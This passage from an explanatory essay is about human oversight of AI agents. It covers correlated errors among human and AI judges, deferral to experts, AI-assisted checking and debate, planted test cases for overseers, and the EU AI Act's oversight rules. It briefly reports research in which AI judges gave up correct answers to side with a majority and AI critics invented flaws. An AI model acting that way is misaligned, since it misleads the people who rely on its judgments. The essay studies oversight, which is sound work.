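People make some of the same mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people recruited online to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received about five ratings, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because raters differed in skill and ties counted as "inaccurate", but most raters were evidently wrong about some sentences.

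Errors can be more strongly correlated in panels of AI judges than in the example with the faulty manual, where the correlation is about 0.59 (0 means that judges err independently and 1 that they always err together). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 on one test for panels made up of copies of a single model, and panels that mixed different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

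The voting rule matters as well. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers rejected an obviously dangerous command. If three such testers reviewed each command independently and the majority decided, they would block only 5% of dangerous commands, because majority voting makes a group less accurate than a single member when members are usually wrong. If any one of them could block a command, they would block 35%. But this rule would also block more harmless commands. If each person wrongly rejected 5% of those, the three together would block 14%.

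Any mentor in Ebtekar and Cohen's design can cause a disaster alone, so having several mentors doesn't ensure that they check one another. Extra people add protection only if someone else has to agree before an action takes effect, which means the agent has to wait for more answers.

Overseers may also do better if they answer before talking to each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people answer a factual question alone and then discuss it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

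AI judges in the same research tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and simulated backgrounds, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The researchers had instructed these judges to hold true or false beliefs, so the results may not carry over to people, but they suggest that discussion among similar members can lead a panel away from the right answer.

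### Choosing whom to ask

A panel uses several people's time on every question. A system that learns to defer can instead pick the one person most likely to be right on each case. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extend Mozannar and Sontag's method in this way. The system estimates each expert's chance of being right and follows this rule:

*Ask the expert j with the highest P(expert j is right | x), unless the model's own best answer is more likely to be right.*

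They also propose a way for the system to consult a subset of the experts when it defers. The method uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible answers with a stated chance of containing the true one.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer*, use conformal prediction to choose a single expert without training a deferral model. Their system works as follows:

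1. It takes 1,000 images with known labels and scores how unlikely the model found each true label.
2. It sets a threshold so that, say, 95% of the true labels pass.
3. For a new image, it keeps every label that passes. If only one remains, the model answers.
4. If several remain, it asks the person who has been best at telling those particular labels apart.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15, so the set contains every label the model gives a probability above that. If the model gives an image 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for deer, the set contains cat and dog. The system then asks someone who is right 97% of the time when choosing between cats and dogs but 88% of the time on all images, rather than someone who is right 80% of the time on cats and dogs but 95% of the time on all images.

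Unlike most deferral experiments, this one used recorded answers from individual people, the same crowdworkers that Mou and colleagues studied. The crowdworkers were right 94.9% of the time on average, and one of the models was right 92.4%. With that model, the system was right 99.57% of the time, compared with 98.95% for always asking the most accurate person available for each image. The system also spread the work more evenly, with the busiest person handling about 45 images instead of 184.

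Bary and colleagues report the result from the setting that worked best, so it is somewhat optimistic. The system also had about 200 known answers from each person. In a test with one model, it was less accurate than the most accurate person when it had only about 150. A workplace with six engineers would also give the system far fewer people to choose from than a crowd in which about 50 people had labelled every image.

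A more serious limit for mentor designs is that a 95% conformal guarantee is an average over new cases that resemble the old ones. The agents designed by Plaut and colleagues ask about situations because they are unfamiliar. In those situations, a set of answers built from past cases may leave out the right one far more often than 5% of the time. And once the system has chosen one expert, nobody catches that expert's mistake.

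A system can also choose what information to give the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets it select the pair of expert and advice with the lowest expected loss, including fees. Suppose one radiologist errs on 15% of a certain type of image, and on 14% if she also sees the patient's earlier scan. Another errs on 18% without the earlier scan and 8% with it. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and fetching the scan adds a loss of 0.03, the best choice is the second radiologist with the scan, although the first would be the better choice if neither saw it.

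### Does help from an AI improve human judgement?

Early experiments on AI critiques were encouraging. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who read a model's written critique of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people without one. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that critics can also invent problems. People can also find more flaws and still reach the wrong verdict.

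In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people's verdicts directly by asking them two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that an AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three-quarters of the questions. In the first study, 192 people questioned the AI in conversation. In the second, 106 freelancers saw its answer and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received the AI's suggestions for what to look up.

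*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

Carro and colleagues tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each participant first chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one of the statements and participants could question it.

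| Help from the AI | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Research suggestions, added to the AI's answer (Recchia and colleagues) | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Two likeliest answers, on hard questions (Xu and colleagues) | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| One AI arguing for one side (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |

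In the first three rows, people with help were about as accurate as the AI or slightly less so, which they could have achieved by copying it. An overseer is useful only if she catches the AI's mistakes, and the evidence that help makes people better at this is weaker. In the study by Xu and colleagues, seeing the AI's answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also split each question into parts and sent people the parts on which the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three kinds of question but not at all on detecting deception.

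Help with checking an AI's answers sometimes misled people. In the first wave of Recchia and colleagues' second study, people who received the AI's research suggestions did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions. Even people without the suggestions became more confident in the AI's answers after 20 minutes of research, including when those answers were wrong.

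The debate result is more hopeful, but less impressive than a 16-point gain sounds. Guessing would be right half the time, and the judges started below that, at 41%, because many of them held a false belief about the topic. After the debate they were 8 points above guessing. The group that heard only one side ended 9 points lower than the debate group, but the percentages fit groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, small enough for that gap to be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a higher accuracy, 70.1%, for people who judged debates about COVID-19.

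Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. An organisation therefore could not assume that a debate format tested on people would still work if it replaced the human judges with an AI model.

The kind of help an AI gives human raters seems to matter more than the amount. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and passed 280 others to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the human raters' majority judgment was right 71.3% of the time. The combined system was right on 89.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When raters also saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing raters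 the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely on the AI too much.

Similarly, in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers did not significantly change people's accuracy overall, but it made them more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

An engineer who serves as a mentor would probably gain more from seeing the sensor readings the agent flagged than from seeing the action it recommends. But designers would have to keep checking that the assistance still improves the engineer's judgment. As the raters in Jain and colleagues' study gained practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help began to lower it.

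Relying on the same source of help can also undo the benefit of having several overseers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, and closer agreement could mean that the critique was good. But if the critique had missed a fatal flaw, all four people would probably have missed it too. Three engineers who consult the same assistant could likewise share its mistakes, so their oversight may be closer to that of one person than that of three.

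### Testing the overseer with planted cases

Airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. After the screener responds, the machine reveals that the threat was fake, and the airport records whether the screener caught it. This solves the problem that real threats are too rare to show whether a screener would notice one. Mentor designs have the same problem with real emergencies.

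Planted cases may also keep people alert. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planting threats in airport bags makes them less rare, though planting one in every second bag would be impractical.

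Anthropic used the same idea when it showed its testers a fake dangerous command. This measured how closely they were reading, which an approval rate alone cannot do.

Designers could measure a mentor's current reliability by mixing test requests into her normal ones. They would know the correct answers to the test requests, which most mentor designs don't provide. They would intercept her answers to these requests before they took effect, and tell her afterwards which ones were tests. The agent could use her recent results to decide when to ask her, or a manager could use them to decide when she needs a break or more training.

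It is hard to collect enough results on a mentor before her accuracy changes. If she receives 20 planted cases in a week and misses four, her true miss rate could be from about 6% to 44%. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%, but by then the oldest results may no longer reflect her accuracy. Designers could combine many people's results to learn how accuracy usually falls over a shift, and use each person's own results to spot large departures from that pattern.

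Planted cases could also show how much protection a panel provides. Suppose three overseers review the same 100 cases and each misses five. Designers can check whether they missed the same ones. No overlap would suggest that their errors are independent. If all three missed the same three cases, the result would match the example in which the majority is wrong about 3.1% of the time.

People may come to treat real emergencies as tests. If one request in 50 is a planted threat and one in a million is a real one, planted threats outnumber real ones by 20,000 to one. An engineer who spots a threat would be right to assume it is probably a test. The system should therefore reveal a test only after she has finished responding, so that she has to respond to tests and real threats in the same way.

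Planted cases test a mentor's attention better than her competence in a new situation, because designers can plant only threats they have thought of. Permission requests are also easier to fake than a failing industrial plant. Testing a mentor who has to take control would require a realistic simulator, and she can't respond to a real fire while she is dealing with a simulated one.

### What the law requires

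Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

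These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 5% of false matches, both will confirm 0.25% of them when their errors are independent. If three of those five percentage points are shared, for instance because some pairs of faces look alike to everyone, both will confirm about 3%. Separate checks stop one person from influencing the other, but they don't prevent both from being misled by the same photograph.

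In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight most of them call for. He argued that these policies can do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms, because a human overseer makes a system look safer than it is and gives its makers and users someone else to blame. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

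Anthropic's figures illustrate the concern about legitimacy. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have done no harm, though it would have helped very little. But if a company left out the automated check because a human was already approving every command, the share of dangerous commands blocked would fall from 89% to about 14%.

The concern about blame also has a precedent. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin notes that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver had been streaming a television show, which Htin regards as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that rarely fails.

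One reply to Green is that institutions can plan for overseers who fail. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrows principles from democratic government, which has long had to limit the damage unreliable officials can do. On this view, the evidence against individual overseers is a reason to redesign the institution around them, not necessarily to give up on human oversight.

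Htin argues that laws such as Article 14 require oversight but do not ensure that people are able to provide it. Htin proposes that organisations that use AI should have a legal duty to design the work around human limits. For example, a judge could have to write down her own reasoning before she sees an algorithm's risk score. Organisations should also train overseers on the system's failures as well as its normal operation. If an AI causes unexplained harm, Htin argues, courts should presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard.

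Htin builds on a test that American courts use for negligence. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a plant operator faces one decision a year in which a mistake would cost €10 million, and a single engineer gets it wrong 5% of the time. Two more engineers would cost €300,000 a year. If all three err independently, a majority vote prevents about €430,000 of expected harm, so the operator would be negligent not to hire them. If all three make the same mistake 3% of the time and each errs independently another 2%, the vote prevents only about €190,000, and the operator may reasonably do without the extra engineers. A court would need to know how often the engineers make the same mistake, which few organisations measure.

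Neither reply fully answers Green when the AI knows more than its overseer. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys software because it detects tumours no doctor can see. A doctor asked to verify its findings can't do so by eye. A presumption against the developer would at least stop the blame from falling on the doctor. But a developer can follow a recognised standard and still sell a system that makes mistakes, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of those mistakes that an overseer must catch.
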